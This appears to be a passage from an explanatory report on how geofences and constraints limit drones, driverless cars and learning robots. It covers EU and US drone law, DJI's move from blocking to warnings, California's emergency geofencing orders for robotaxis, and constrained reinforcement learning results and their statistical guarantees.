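This guarantee holds whenever its assumptions are met, but flying conditions can break them. Tall buildings block and reflect satellite signals, so an allowance for position error that suits an open field may be too small in a city street. If the true position error were 20 metres towards the zone, the drone would stop 15 metres inside it. If a tailwind halved the braking rate, the drone would need 57.5 metres instead of 35. Many zones also have a lower or upper limit, so the software needs a similar margin for height.

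A warning has to come earlier than an automatic stop. If the pilot takes three seconds to notice the alert and release the control stick, on top of the half-second delay, the drone travels 52.5 metres before it starts to brake. The alert must therefore appear 80 metres from the line, and it works only if the pilot responds.

### EU law requires drones to warn

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) governs how people fly drones, and its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019) governs how manufacturers build them.

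Regulation 2019/947 provides for geographical zones. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, these are parts of the airspace where the authorities allow, restrict or exclude drones to address risks to safety, security, privacy, personal data or the environment. Public authorities define these zones, whereas under the Machinery Regulation the manufacturer defines a machine's movement space.

Britain kept a version of Article 15 after leaving the EU. Under the text in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Article 15 Operational conditions for UAS geographical zones*, a zone may prohibit some or all drone flights, attach conditions to them or require permission in advance. It may also admit only certain classes of drone, or only drones with particular equipment, such as remote identification or geo-awareness.

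The geo-awareness function tells a pilot about the zones. Regulation 2019/945 requires it in classes C1, C2 and C3, which cover most ready-made drones between 250 grams and 25 kilograms. The pilot must be able to load and update zone data. The function must alert the pilot when the drone may breach a zone and when its positioning is too poor for the function to work properly. The second alert narrows the grounding gap a little, because a pilot who knows the position is unreliable can stop relying on the map.

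The EU regulation does not require the drone to stop at the boundary. It relies on the drone to inform the pilot, who decides whether to cross. A manufacturer may add a blocking function, but it must not make the flight less safe, and the pilot must receive clear information when it prevents the drone from entering an area.

In February 2026, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* promised to improve the digital publication of zones and raised the possibility of extending geo-awareness to all drones above 100 grams. On blocking flights, the Commission committed only to assessing the technical conditions for future geofencing that could keep compliant drones from entering sensitive areas by mistake. The Straits Times' *EU eyes tighter registration, no-fly zones to tackle drone threats* reports that the eventual aim is software that blocks such flights.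 EU officials admitted that tighter controls would not stop people intent on causing trouble, but expected these controls to help the authorities recognise legitimate flights.

### US law relies on the pilot and on identification

The FAA told Popular Science that it does not require drone manufacturers to include geofencing. Pilots are responsible for getting permission to enter controlled airspace and for avoiding restricted areas.

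The United States relies on Remote ID, which came fully into effect in early 2024, to help enforce these duties. AAAE explains that a drone must, with limited exceptions, broadcast information about itself and its pilot, including location. Like a number plate, this can help police find a pilot whose drone has entered a forbidden zone, but it doesn't keep the drone out. Pilots can also switch it off on drones under 250 grams, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025).

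Under the FAA's current Part 107 rules, most commercial pilots or their observers must keep the drone in view unless the agency grants an individual waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The proposed Part 108 rules would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. Drones flying under them would have to stay at or below 400 feet (about 120 metres) and take off from access-controlled sites with FAA-approved boundaries, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*.

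The final version of Part 108 entered White House review on 10 July 2026, and the law gave the FAA until 7 December to issue it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). A government shutdown and a second round of consultation had already delayed it. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026), Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, says officials worried about tying the rules to technology that might soon be outdated. A law requiring a particular kind of geofence would run the same risk.

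The FAA is also working on a system for restricting drones around fixed sites such as power stations, refineries and prisons, which Congress first requested in 2016. In May, the FAA (2026) proposed letting operators of eligible sites apply for restrictions with defined horizontal and vertical limits. An operator would have to show that the restriction was necessary for aviation safety, to protect people and property, or for national or homeland security. The agency would also consider whether the operator had already taken reasonable steps, such as restricting access on the ground. This resembles a proportionality test, since the FAA would close airspace only when necessary.

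The proposed zone would be a legal restriction only. It would create no physical boundary and would not authorise the site's operator to set up an electronic one. The FAA expects law-abiding pilots to stay away, which would help guards and police pick out suspicious flights. Anyone who entered without permission could face a fine, the loss of a pilot certificate or criminal charges.

A geofence that checks only a drone's position would fit these zones badly. The proposal would let several categories of operator, including commercial pilots under Part 107, fly through a standard zone if they broadcast Remote ID, notify the site and cross in the shortest practicable time. The list of permitted operations does not mention recreational flights. Two identical drones could therefore be at the same coordinates, one legally and one illegally. To tell them apart, the software would also need to confirm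 the pilot's status, the broadcast and the notice to the site. The programmer would also have to choose a numerical limit for "shortest practicable time".

### Why DJI replaced blocking with warnings

DJI voluntarily introduced its geofencing system in 2013, when there were few drone rules. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its US flight apps would replace the company's own map with official FAA data. Former no-fly zones would become "enhanced warning zones", where pilots see an alert but can keep flying. The Verge asked whether any US location, such as a military base or the White House, would still be blocked, and DJI replied that the change applied everywhere (*DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*).

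DJI argued that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, that none of them had made geofencing mandatory in more than a decade, and that Remote ID now gave the authorities a way to enforce the rules. In a second statement, DJI said the old system had two practical problems. Pilots with instant approval from the FAA's automated service could still have to wait for DJI staff to review an application and unlock the drone, a delay that was especially harmful for public safety agencies on rescue work. DJI's zones around airports also followed an international template that did not always match the FAA's airspace.

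The practical complaints are real, but they are better reasons to improve the geofence than to remove the block. DJI could have adopted the FAA's map and still kept the drone from entering restricted zones. It could also have tried to make the FAA's automated approval unlock the drone directly. The argument that pilots are responsible describes the law better than it justifies the change, because a pilot can be fully responsible for a flight and still benefit from a control that prevents mistakes.

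Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of global policy, criticised the decision. In posts quoted by Engadget, he said there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, and warned of the effect on pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Engadget also points out that the block was removed even for drones under 250 grams, whose pilots can turn off Remote ID. Those drones could therefore enter restricted airspace without being identified.

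DJI told its critics that the system had always been an educational tool rather than a means of enforcement, a claim that is hard to reconcile with software that prevented take-off. The company also said that similar changes in Europe in 2024 had produced no evidence of increased risk. When The Verge asked whether DJI had carried out a risk analysis, the company described none and cited the system's voluntary origin, Remote ID and the European experience. That experience is weak support for the US decision, because the earlier changes reportedly kept mandatory no-fly zones around British airports. Neither DJI's statements nor Schulman's quoted posts include incident rates with and without blocking, so they do not show how much the block improved safety.

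The new US system resembles geo-awareness under EU law, except that no US rule requires DJI to provide it. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, told The Verge that the company would voluntarily continue to provide warnings through its apps, as long as pilots kept the apps up to date.

### The collision with a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles

Four days before DJI's change took effect, a drone hit an aircraft fighting the Palisades Fire. The U.S. Attorney's Office describes the collision in *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025).

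On 9 January 2025, Peter Akemann drove to a parking structure in Santa Monica, launched a drone from the top floor and flew it towards Pacific Palisades to look at fire damage. He flew it at least 2,500 metres and lost sight of it. The drone then struck a Super Scooper, a water-dropping aircraft supplied by the government of Quebec and carrying two crew members. The impact left a hole of about 3 by 6 inches (8 by 15 centimetres) in the left wing. The aircraft landed, and maintenance staff took it out of service. Repairs cost at least $65,169.

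The FAA had banned drones near the fires through temporary flight restrictions. KYMA's *Man who flew drone into a firefighting aircraft during Palisades Fire sentenced* reports that the authorities saw no sign that Akemann meant to hit the aircraft. He pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of a drone, and in September a judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison, 30 days of home detention, a $9,500 fine and nearly $150,000 in restitution.

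The drone was a DJI Mini 3 Pro, according to AIN's *Drone Pilot Who Crashed LA Fire Bomber Sentenced* (2025). DJI had not yet switched from blocking to warnings in the United States, so that decision did not cause the crash. The crash does not show that blocking works either, because the drone entered restricted airspace under the old system.

In its account, the Justice Department does not explain why no geofence stopped the drone. The drone's data may have been out of date. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* quotes the website DroneXL, which says that a DJI drone can enforce a new temporary restriction only if it has received the restriction online before the flight. Alternatively, DJI's map may have lacked the restriction or had its boundary in the wrong place.

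With a current map and a working block, the drone would have stayed on the ground if the car park was inside the restricted area, or stopped at the boundary if the car park was outside. The block would have worked even though Akemann lost sight of the drone. A warning would have helped only if he had read it and been willing to turn back. He would have had little time to reconsider, because a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 2,500 metres in less than three minutes.

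A no-fly geofence would not have enforced the separate duty to keep the drone in sight. Software could approximate that duty by limiting the drone's distance from the pilot, and any sensible limit would have ended this flight well before 2,500 metres. But a drone can disappear behind a building or into smoke at 100 metres, so even a strict limit would miss some breaches.

### Outdated maps, authorised flights and determined pilots

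The Los Angeles fires led to new no-fly zones within hours, and a map from the previous week would not have included them. A manufacturer could block take-off whenever the map was more than, say, six hours old. That would protect new zones, but it would also ground drones in places with no internet connection, where mountain rescue teams may need them. DJI's switch to FAA data also depended on pilots connecting the app to the internet and tapping a button to update it.

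A restriction can also begin while a drone is already flying in the affected area. A geofence that makes the drone hover at the first sign of a violation would keep it inside the forbidden zone, possibly in the path of a helicopter. Legal theorists call the duty to leave a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning one that applies once another duty has been broken. To meet it, the software needs a safe route out as well as a rule against entering. California's emergency geofencing orders raise the same problem for driverless cars.

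Some drones need to fly inside no-fly zones. Firefighters use them over fires, for example, and a block that also stops these flights may delay a rescue. DJI's manual unlocking shows that an exception can be available but come too late. An agency could instead hold a permission in advance, limited to named drones and pilots, and activate it when an emergency begins. However, every such permission weakens the block, which is then only as reliable as the process for granting permissions.

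A drone flight can be unlawful even outside a no-fly zone. A pilot using unrestricted airspace can hover a drone outside a bedroom window or fly it dangerously close to a crowd. A geofence treats both flights as compliant because it checks only the drone's location.

People who want to enter a zone can choose a drone without a geofence or tamper with one that has it. Blocking therefore mainly protects against ignorance, inattention and impatience. It is still worthwhile around airports and active fires, where one careless flight could bring down an aircraft. Warnings are easier to defend where the danger is smaller and many flights have permission. Schulman referred to a "risk-based approach" of this kind when he defended geofencing, and the reported decision to keep mandatory zones around British airports is consistent with it.

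## California's emergency geofencing orders for driverless cars

When a new no-fly zone appears, a drone may still be using a map that is hours or days old. California has tried to shorten such delays for driverless cars. Since 1 July 2026, police officers, firefighters and dispatchers have been able to send a robotaxi company an emergency geofencing message. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid an area.

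The state legislature created this power in Assembly Bill 1777, which became law in September 2024. The San Francisco blackout came after the law passed but before the power took effect. The San Francisco Fire Department has repeatedly complained about driverless cars entering emergency zones, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*.

### Who can send an order and what it contains

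FindLaw (2025) publishes the final text as section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code. The section defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. Dispatchers, police and other peace officers, and first responders can send a message, but the list is not exhaustive.

The message must identify a location by street address, intersection, coordinates or some other customary method, and state the order's initial duration, which the official may later extend. Any commonly available means of communication is acceptable, so a phone call would probably count. Before sending a first message, an official notifies the company, which then has 30 business days to supply the information both sides need.

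The statute doesn't specify how the company should relay the order to its cars. The company would normally convert the location into a boundary on its map and send that boundary to the fleet over a mobile network. Each car's planner would then reject routes into the zone, and any car already inside would search for a route out.

If that fails, officials can call the company's emergency line about a particular car. A remote operator must answer within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Officials beside the car can also reach an operator through a two-way voice device.

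The statute bars the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) from renewing or expanding a permit unless the company certifies that it meets the duties on phone lines, voice devices and manual overrides. This condition doesn't mention geofencing. In April 2026, the DMV added geofencing to the certifications a company must give to deploy its cars, through new regulations set out in its *Order to Adopt*. This certification covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), but the statute's geofencing duty has no weight limit.

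### What must happen within two minutes

The statute requires a company to "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area identified" within two minutes of receiving a message, so the company meets the deadline once it sends the instruction. The DMV's regulation uses similar words but puts the time limit at the end, after "leave or avoid an identified area". A reader could take this to mean that the cars must be gone within two minutes, and the website Live in the Future describes the law that way.

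Suppose a car averages 25 mph on an open road or 10 mph in traffic. If the cars had to leave the area within two minutes, any time the company had already used would leave them less time to drive out.

| Time the company takes to send the direction | Time left for the car | Distance at 25 mph | Distance at 10 mph | Distance in a blocked street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 120 s | 1,340 m | 540 m | 0 m |
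| 10 s | 110 s | 1,230 m | 490 m | 0 m |
| 60 s | 60 s | 670 m | 270 m | 0 m |
| 110 s | 10 s | 110 m | 45 m | 0 m |

If the company only has to send the direction in time, it complies in every case in the table, including those where no car moves.

The drafting history favours this more lenient reading. Commenters told the DMV that its 2025 draft went beyond the statute. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* says the department agreed and changed its definition of an avoidance area to say that a company must "issue direction" to its fleet. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which announced the final rules, adds that any car already inside the zone "must exit", but gives no separate deadline.

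The lenient reading is also easier to check. A server log records when the message arrived and when the company sent the direction to its cars, but not whether the street is clear. The stricter reading is closer to what a fire crew needs, but under it a company could break the law because human drivers had boxed in its car.

Even a delay within the two-minute legal limit can make the problem worse. If a car is 1.3 kilometres away and travelling at 25 mph when the message arrives, it could enter the zone before the company sends its direction. A company that wants to keep cars away from a fire should therefore automate as much of the process as it can and aim to respond in less than two minutes.

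It would be more useful to measure how long each car takes to leave and what delays it. Section 38751 doesn't require companies or officials to report this or the number of messages officials send. In comments on the 2025 draft, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), suggested a working group of public agencies to regularly discuss how well companies respond.

### Checking the sender and drawing the zone

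The statute doesn't specify how a company should check that a message is genuine. The company could issue passcodes during the set-up period or record the numbers of dispatch centres. But an officer from a neighbouring town might call without having registered, and the company would have to decide whether to obey at once or use part of its two minutes to call back.

It would be sensible for a company to obey an order covering a small zone first and verify it afterwards. A hoax that closes one block for half an hour causes a few detours, but ignoring a real order could leave a car parked across a fire hose. If an order would clear half a city, the company should call back to confirm it before obeying. The DMV requires companies to certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands", but those defences may not stop a hoax call, because the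 company itself would send the command to its cars.

The company may also have to decide how large the zone is, because the official may give only an address or an intersection without saying how far the zone extends around it. A circle with a radius of 100 metres covers about 3 hectares, while one with a radius of 300 metres covers about 28. The larger circle keeps driverless cars off the streets that fire engines use to approach, but it disrupts more trips, and cars already inside have to drive further to leave.

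The zone's shape also matters, because if the boundary falls in the middle of a block, cars may drive up to it and stop, blocking the street just outside. Extending the boundary to the nearest intersections would give them somewhere to turn. Coordinates could define the shape exactly, but a firefighter arriving at a burning building is unlikely to have time to read them out.

The DMV's 2025 draft would have kept a zone in place until the agency that requested it cleared it. SFMTA, writing with San Francisco's police and fire departments, objected that this would burden dispatchers and responders. It asked the DMV to follow the statute, under which an order expires unless an official extends it, and the DMV agreed.

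The draft worked more like an emergency stop on a robot arm, which stays in force until somebody deliberately releases it. This was safer for fire crews, because forgetting to clear a zone would have kept driverless cars off the street longer than necessary. Under the final rule, the cars may return while hoses still lie across the road if a crew forgets to extend the order, but the rule saves work for people who are already busy. A company could reduce the risk of an early return by contacting the official a few minutes before the order expires.

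### Cars already inside the zone

A car already inside the zone when the restriction begins needs a separate rule for leaving, as does a drone inside a new flight restriction. The planner could allow routes out of the zone and reject routes further in.

The shortest route out of the area may take a car past the emergency. A car 50 metres from the boundary might have to pass the fire engine to reach it, while a clear route in the other direction is 400 metres long. The message doesn't have to specify an exit, and the car may not know where the hoses are. Remote staff could ask the official which streets to use, but that would take up their time.

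A car boxed in by traffic can't obey an order to leave. Its next best action is to pull over far enough for an ambulance to pass. If it can't do that either, it should report its position to remote staff, who can move it on an official's instructions or let the official drive it away. If a car has a manual override, the company must give police and firefighters access to it in an emergency and train them to use it.

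Driverless cars became stranded in San Francisco on 4 July, three days after the power took effect. Live in the Future reports that about a dozen Waymo cars sat in gridlock until their batteries ran out and tow trucks removed them. The article places the incident 17 days after the law took effect, so its details deserve some caution. An order sent once the street was full could not have moved those cars, but an earlier one might have kept some of them out.

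It is also doubtful whether officials could have used the power to prevent ordinary holiday congestion, because the statute requires a "sudden, unexpected occurrence". The definition would be easier to meet if an ambulance needed to get through the traffic.

The section makes no exception for cars with passengers. A passenger whose destination is inside the zone will have to get out elsewhere, which may be difficult for someone who can't walk far. The car also shouldn't let a passenger out beside a fire to leave sooner. In a wildfire, a strict order could turn back an empty car on its way to collect somebody who needs to escape. The official could handle such cases by drawing a smaller zone, or the company could request permission for a particular car, but either would take time.

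A car that has lost its connection doesn't receive the order. The company may still have met its deadline, because the statute requires it to issue a direction but doesn't require proof that each car received it. A careful company would have every car confirm receipt. If 48 of 50 cars near a fire confirm, remote staff know which two to look for and can warn the crew.

The DMV requires a redundant communications network for monitoring driverless cars and a description of what happens when the link fails. SFMTA complained that the 2025 draft set no such standards for the link between responders and the company. The final clauses on the emergency line and the voice device require an answer within 30 seconds but don't require a backup network.

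### Conflicting orders from an officer on the street

An officer beside a car may know something that the person who sent the message doesn't. The message may require the car to leave the zone while the officer holds up a hand to stop it, perhaps because somebody is lying behind it. Another officer might wave a car through the zone because every other road is closed.

Section 38751 doesn't establish whether the geofence or the officer's instruction takes priority. The officer's instruction should normally prevail, because it is more specific and the officer can see the car. The geofence would then be a default that an officer at the scene can suspend for one vehicle. The car must still recognise the officer's gesture and distinguish an officer from a pedestrian waving for a ride, which is another example of the grounding gap. When the car is unsure, it can stop and call a remote operator,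 who can speak to the officer through the voice device.

The officer also needs to know what the car is about to do. An early version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Autonomous vehicles* (2024), would have required a signal readable from 100 feet (30 metres) in front of or behind the car. The signal would have shown, for example, that the car would remain stationary or was following an official's direction. The final statute omits this requirement.

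The DMV later proposed requiring an indicator that responders could read from outside, then dropped that requirement as well. In comments on the revised draft, SFMTA said the DMV had accepted industry arguments and that the change increased hazards for responders. The final regulation requires only a light or display inside the cabin to show when the automated system is on. An officer outside therefore has no guaranteed way to see whether a stopped car has received the order, and may step in front of it just as it starts moving in response.

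### How California can punish violations

Section 38751 sets no fine for ignoring a geofencing message, so the DMV relies on its power over permits. It can reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person on board. It can also suspend or revoke the permit, normally after 30 days' notice, or at once if the cars pose an "imminent hazard". Limited restrictions are a more credible threat than suspension, since the DMV would be unlikely to shut down a whole fleet because one car was slow to leave.

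The department used these powers in November 2026, when it ordered Waymo off California's freeways because of an imminent hazard (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, so the case didn't concern an emergency geofence.

Police can also send a company a notice of noncompliance when they see one of its cars commit an apparent traffic violation. The company must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. It is less clear whether an officer could issue one for a car that stays in a closed zone, because the statute places the geofencing duty on the company rather than the car.

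### Federal pressure and fines from 2028

In July 2026 the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to driverless-car companies about a "pattern" of interference with first responders, according to Moon's *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (2026). It wanted changes by the end of the month, KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) reports. In September, after months of headlines about driverless taxis impeding emergency crews, San Diego's council called for more safeguards, according to Trevellyan's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026).

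In July, California congressman Kevin Mullin proposed a federal law that his office says includes standard emergency procedures, a 24-hour hotline and "geofence notices". GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) says companies would have to comply with geofence requests within two minutes, which leaves the same ambiguity as in California. The notices would also cover an "ongoing safety hazard", which seems broader than California's definition of an emergency and might include foreseeable heavy holiday traffic.

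San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, supports the bill. After several traffic breakdowns involving driverless cars, he also asked the state to require proof that the cars can handle large crowds and unusual traffic, according to KQED.

The industry has welcomed California's rules in general terms. Jeff Farrah, chief executive of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, told CBS News that they give companies "a clear, workable path to test and deploy". Lawyers at Covington say the rules could face a legal challenge, since requirements for equipment such as the voice device may encroach on NHTSA's authority over vehicle design. That argument is weaker against the geofencing duty, which governs where a company sends its cars and doesn't prescribe any hardware.

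Senate Bill 1246, which became law in California on 30 September 2026, also allows local penalties when a driverless car blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. The penalties can reach $10,000 and start in 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Unlike the two-minute limit, this rule depends on whether the car is still in the way. However, a car could block an ambulance for 29 minutes without incurring the penalty, which is far too long for somebody waiting for help.

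The new law may help more by getting stranded cars moved. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (August 2026), Damon Conklin, a lobbyist for California's cities, wrote that existing law didn't require companies to send anyone to the scene. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), the new law requires commercial driverless cars to have a manual override that local technicians, first responders and other trained people can use to steer, brake and move the car. Companies must also give state regulators data on response times and emergency responses.

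## Legged robots trained under constraints: what a limit in the reward guarantees

A driverless car's planner can reject a route into a closed street. Many legged robots have no comparable step for checking a rule, because a neural network sets the target position of every joint 10 to 50 times a second. Engineers therefore often build limits into training. These limits can greatly reduce violations but rarely rule them out.

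### Markov decision processes with a cost limit

Engineers usually describe the training problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (such as the robot's joint angles, speeds and tilt), a set of actions, a reward *r* for each step, and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected reward:

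*R*(π) = E[Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)]

Here *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the state and action at step *t*, Σ sums over the steps of a run, and E is the average over all the runs the policy could produce. The discount factor γ is 1 or slightly less, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count a little less than early ones.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost *c*, which measures whatever the designer has to limit. The cost might be 1 each time the robot enters a forbidden zone and 0 otherwise. The expected cost *C*(π) is the same sum with *c* in place of *r*, and the problem becomes:

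maximise *R*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*

where *d* is the limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this one of the most popular ways to state a safety limit, partly because cost and reward have the same mathematical form.

### Fixed penalties and moving multipliers

The simplest way to discourage violations is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each one. The designer chooses the size of the penalty before training and finds out afterwards how many violations remain. Suppose a shortcut through a forbidden zone saves the robot time worth 5 points. With a penalty of 3 points, the best policy takes the shortcut every time, and with a penalty of 6 it never does. The penalty needed therefore depends on how much the robot gains from the violation.

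*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes training a Unitree G1 humanoid to squat while keeping its base at least 0.4 metres above the floor. A well-chosen fixed penalty worked about as well as the paper's constrained method, but the right penalty size depended heavily on the task, and the researchers saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

The Lagrangian method adjusts the price during training. It combines reward, cost and limit in one expression:

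*L*(π, λ) = *R*(π) − λ(*C*(π) − *d*)

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost and is never negative. Training alternates between improving the policy, which raises *L* at the current price, and updating the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(*C*(π) − *d*))

The step size η is a small positive number, and in practice *C*(π) is the average over recent runs. If the limit is 2 violations per run and the robot averages 5, a step size of 0.1 raises λ by 0.3. λ keeps rising until the average drops to 2. If the average falls below 2, λ decreases and training puts more weight on the task. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward violations.

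The designer now sets a limit on a quantity, such as entries per run, instead of a penalty in points. This is closer to the form of many legal limits, although a law that forbids entry outright implies a *d* of zero. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) reports that the method's multiplier can oscillate and that its results are sensitive to the training settings.

### A robot trained from constraints alone

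Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, removed the reward altogether. Their robot, Sony's Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels, and its task was to stand up from a random starting pose. The researchers set the reward to zero and described the task through five kinds of constraint:

- At the end of the run, each hip angle and leg extension had to be within 0.001 radians or metres of its target.
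- The robot must not fall.
- Its body must not touch the floor.
- No hip joint could turn faster than 2 radians (about 115 degrees) per second.
- The body had to finish almost parallel to the floor.

Each constraint had its own multiplier, which started at zero. The researchers trained the policy in simulation for a million iterations, beginning with poses close to upright and moving on to harder ones. They ended a simulated run whenever a hip exceeded the speed limit.

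In a comparison that used only the pose and fall constraints, the method brought the simulated robot upright, while five hand-designed reward functions failed. Ishihara and colleagues claim only that a working reward function is hard to find, not that none exists.

With all five constraints, the body still touched the floor 0.6 per cent of the time, averaged over ten simulated runs. The highest hip speed in each run averaged 1.67 radians per second, which is below the limit, but individual runs may have exceeded it. Without the speed constraint, that average was 3.0 or 8.9, depending on which other constraints applied. The constraints also interfered with each other. Adding the contact constraint cut floor contact from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, but then adding the speed constraint raised it to 1.0 per cent.

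In theory, a limit of zero rules out violations entirely, because a count that cannot be negative averages zero only if violations have no chance of happening. The remaining floor contact therefore means that training had not met the limit. With *d* at zero, the update rule above can never lower the multiplier. In the experiment, the weights on contact and hip speed rose gradually during training.

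The physical robot then stood up from all 19 poses the researchers tried, without further training. Ten poses came from the simulation, and nine were harder ones with extended legs. Ishihara and colleagues give no contact or speed measurements for these trials, which therefore show that the robot could do the task but not that it stayed within its limits.

### Robots driven by vision-language models

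A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model under constraints to control a simulated household robot. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. Each violation added 1 to a count. Violations included hitting an obstacle the robot had seen earlier, damaging fragile things near its target and touching an active stove.

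The researchers compared their model with one trained for the task alone using an earlier method. They set the cost limit at 20 per cent of that model's cost.

| Task | Violations per run, task training only | Violations per run, with cost limit | Success, task training only | Success, with cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.36 | 1.85 | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| Pick up an object | 7.08 | 0.37 | 91.2% | 92.8% |
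| Find and pick up | 43.36 | 8.08 | 60.5% | 63.7% |

Over the three tasks, violations fell by about 84 per cent without any loss of success. No fixed penalty that met the limit achieved as high a success rate as the moving multiplier.

But the limit was generous. For the search task, it was 20 per cent of the earlier model's violations, or about 2.3 per run, so the new model complied while averaging nearly two violations per search. A court is unlikely to find that reducing collisions to a fifth of their previous number amounts to reasonable care.

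The results also depended on which hazards the training included. A model trained in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards averaged 5.01 violations per search. When the researchers changed the colours, lighting and materials of the rooms in another test, the fully trained model's average rose from 1.85 to 3.21, above the limit used in training. The multiplier could not correct for this because it operates only during training.

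Tayal and Nambi tried to reduce the remaining violations with a second neural network, which estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. Training improves only task performance where the estimate is favourable and only safety elsewhere. In five simulated environments, the average cost was 57 per cent lower than with Zhang and colleagues' method, and the success rate was 13 percentage points higher. But a small wheeled robot in a cluttered room reached its goal without a violation in only 54 per cent of runs.

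The second network learned from safety scores that a vision-language model gave to each camera image. For the wheeled robot, each score combined the answers to five questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle was and whether the robot was heading towards it, using weights that the researchers set by hand. If the scoring model fails to detect a glass door, the robot may never learn to avoid it, so the grounding gap can also arise during training.

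### Limits on the average, on probability and at every step

Suppose a designer sets a limit of 0.01 forbidden-zone entries per run, on average. A robot that makes 10,000 runs can enter the zone 100 times and still meet this limit, whether the entries occur in 100 different runs or all in one. The table compares the average limit with two stricter kinds for both cases, assuming that each case reflects the robot's true long-run behaviour. *N* is the number of entries in a run.

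| Limit | Formula | 100 runs with one entry each | One run with 100 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the average | E[*N*] ≤ 0.01 | Met | Met |
| On probability | P(*N* ≥ 1) ≤ 0.001 | Broken | Met |
| At every step | No entry at any step, with probability 1 | Broken | Broken |

A legal ban on entering a zone corresponds to the limit in the last row. An engineer who uses either of the other limits turns the ban into a tolerated rate of entry and should be able to justify that rate.

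A limit on the average number of entries can also limit the probability of any entry. If *N* is the number of entries in a run, every run with an entry contributes at least 1 to the average, so P(*N* ≥ 1) ≤ E[*N*]. An average of 0.01 entries per run means that at most 1 per cent of runs include an entry. This works only when every violation adds at least 1 to the measured total, which may not be true if the total is a number of seconds or a force.

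Wachi and colleagues explain that training directly on a probability limit is difficult, so researchers often use this inequality or another approximation. When researchers trained the G1 to squat, training on the probability of a safe run tended to stall, possibly because the robot received only one safe-or-unsafe signal per run, so they used a cost at every step instead. They acknowledge that their experiments did not meet some assumptions behind their mathematical guarantee, including the number of runs needed for each update.

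When a limit applies only to average harm, even the best policy can do much more harm in some runs than in others. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints (2021)* gives an example with two actions, one that earns a point and does one unit of damage, and one that earns nothing and does no damage. If no run may exceed five units of damage, the best policy takes the damaging action five times and then stops. If the limit is an average of five units per run, the best policy takes the damaging action with probability 5/6 at each step until it first chooses the other. Average damage is then exactly five units, but about a third of runs exceed that, and about 2.6 per cent do at least 20 units.

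*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (2026)* guarantees with high probability that every policy selected during learning has an expected cost within the limit. Because expected cost is an average over runs, a 99 per cent guarantee of this kind does not mean that 99 per cent of runs are free of violations.

### How much clean testing can show

Testing can put a limit on the violation rate without any knowledge of how the policy works. Suppose a robot completes *n* independent runs without a violation. If the true probability of a violation is *p* per run, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

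(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Tachyon 3 succeeded in all 19 attempts, which gives an exact upper bound of about 15 per cent on its failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, 19 successes in a row would occur less than one time in twenty. This bound is optimistic because it treats the poses as a random sample of those the robot would meet in use, when in fact the researchers chose them.

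The same calculation works for hours of operation. Performance level d limits dangerous failures to one per million hours. Showing that violations occur no more often than that takes about three million hours without one. Running day and night, a single robot would need 342 years and a fleet of 1,000 would need 125 days. If one violation occurred, the total needed would rise to about 4.7 million hours.

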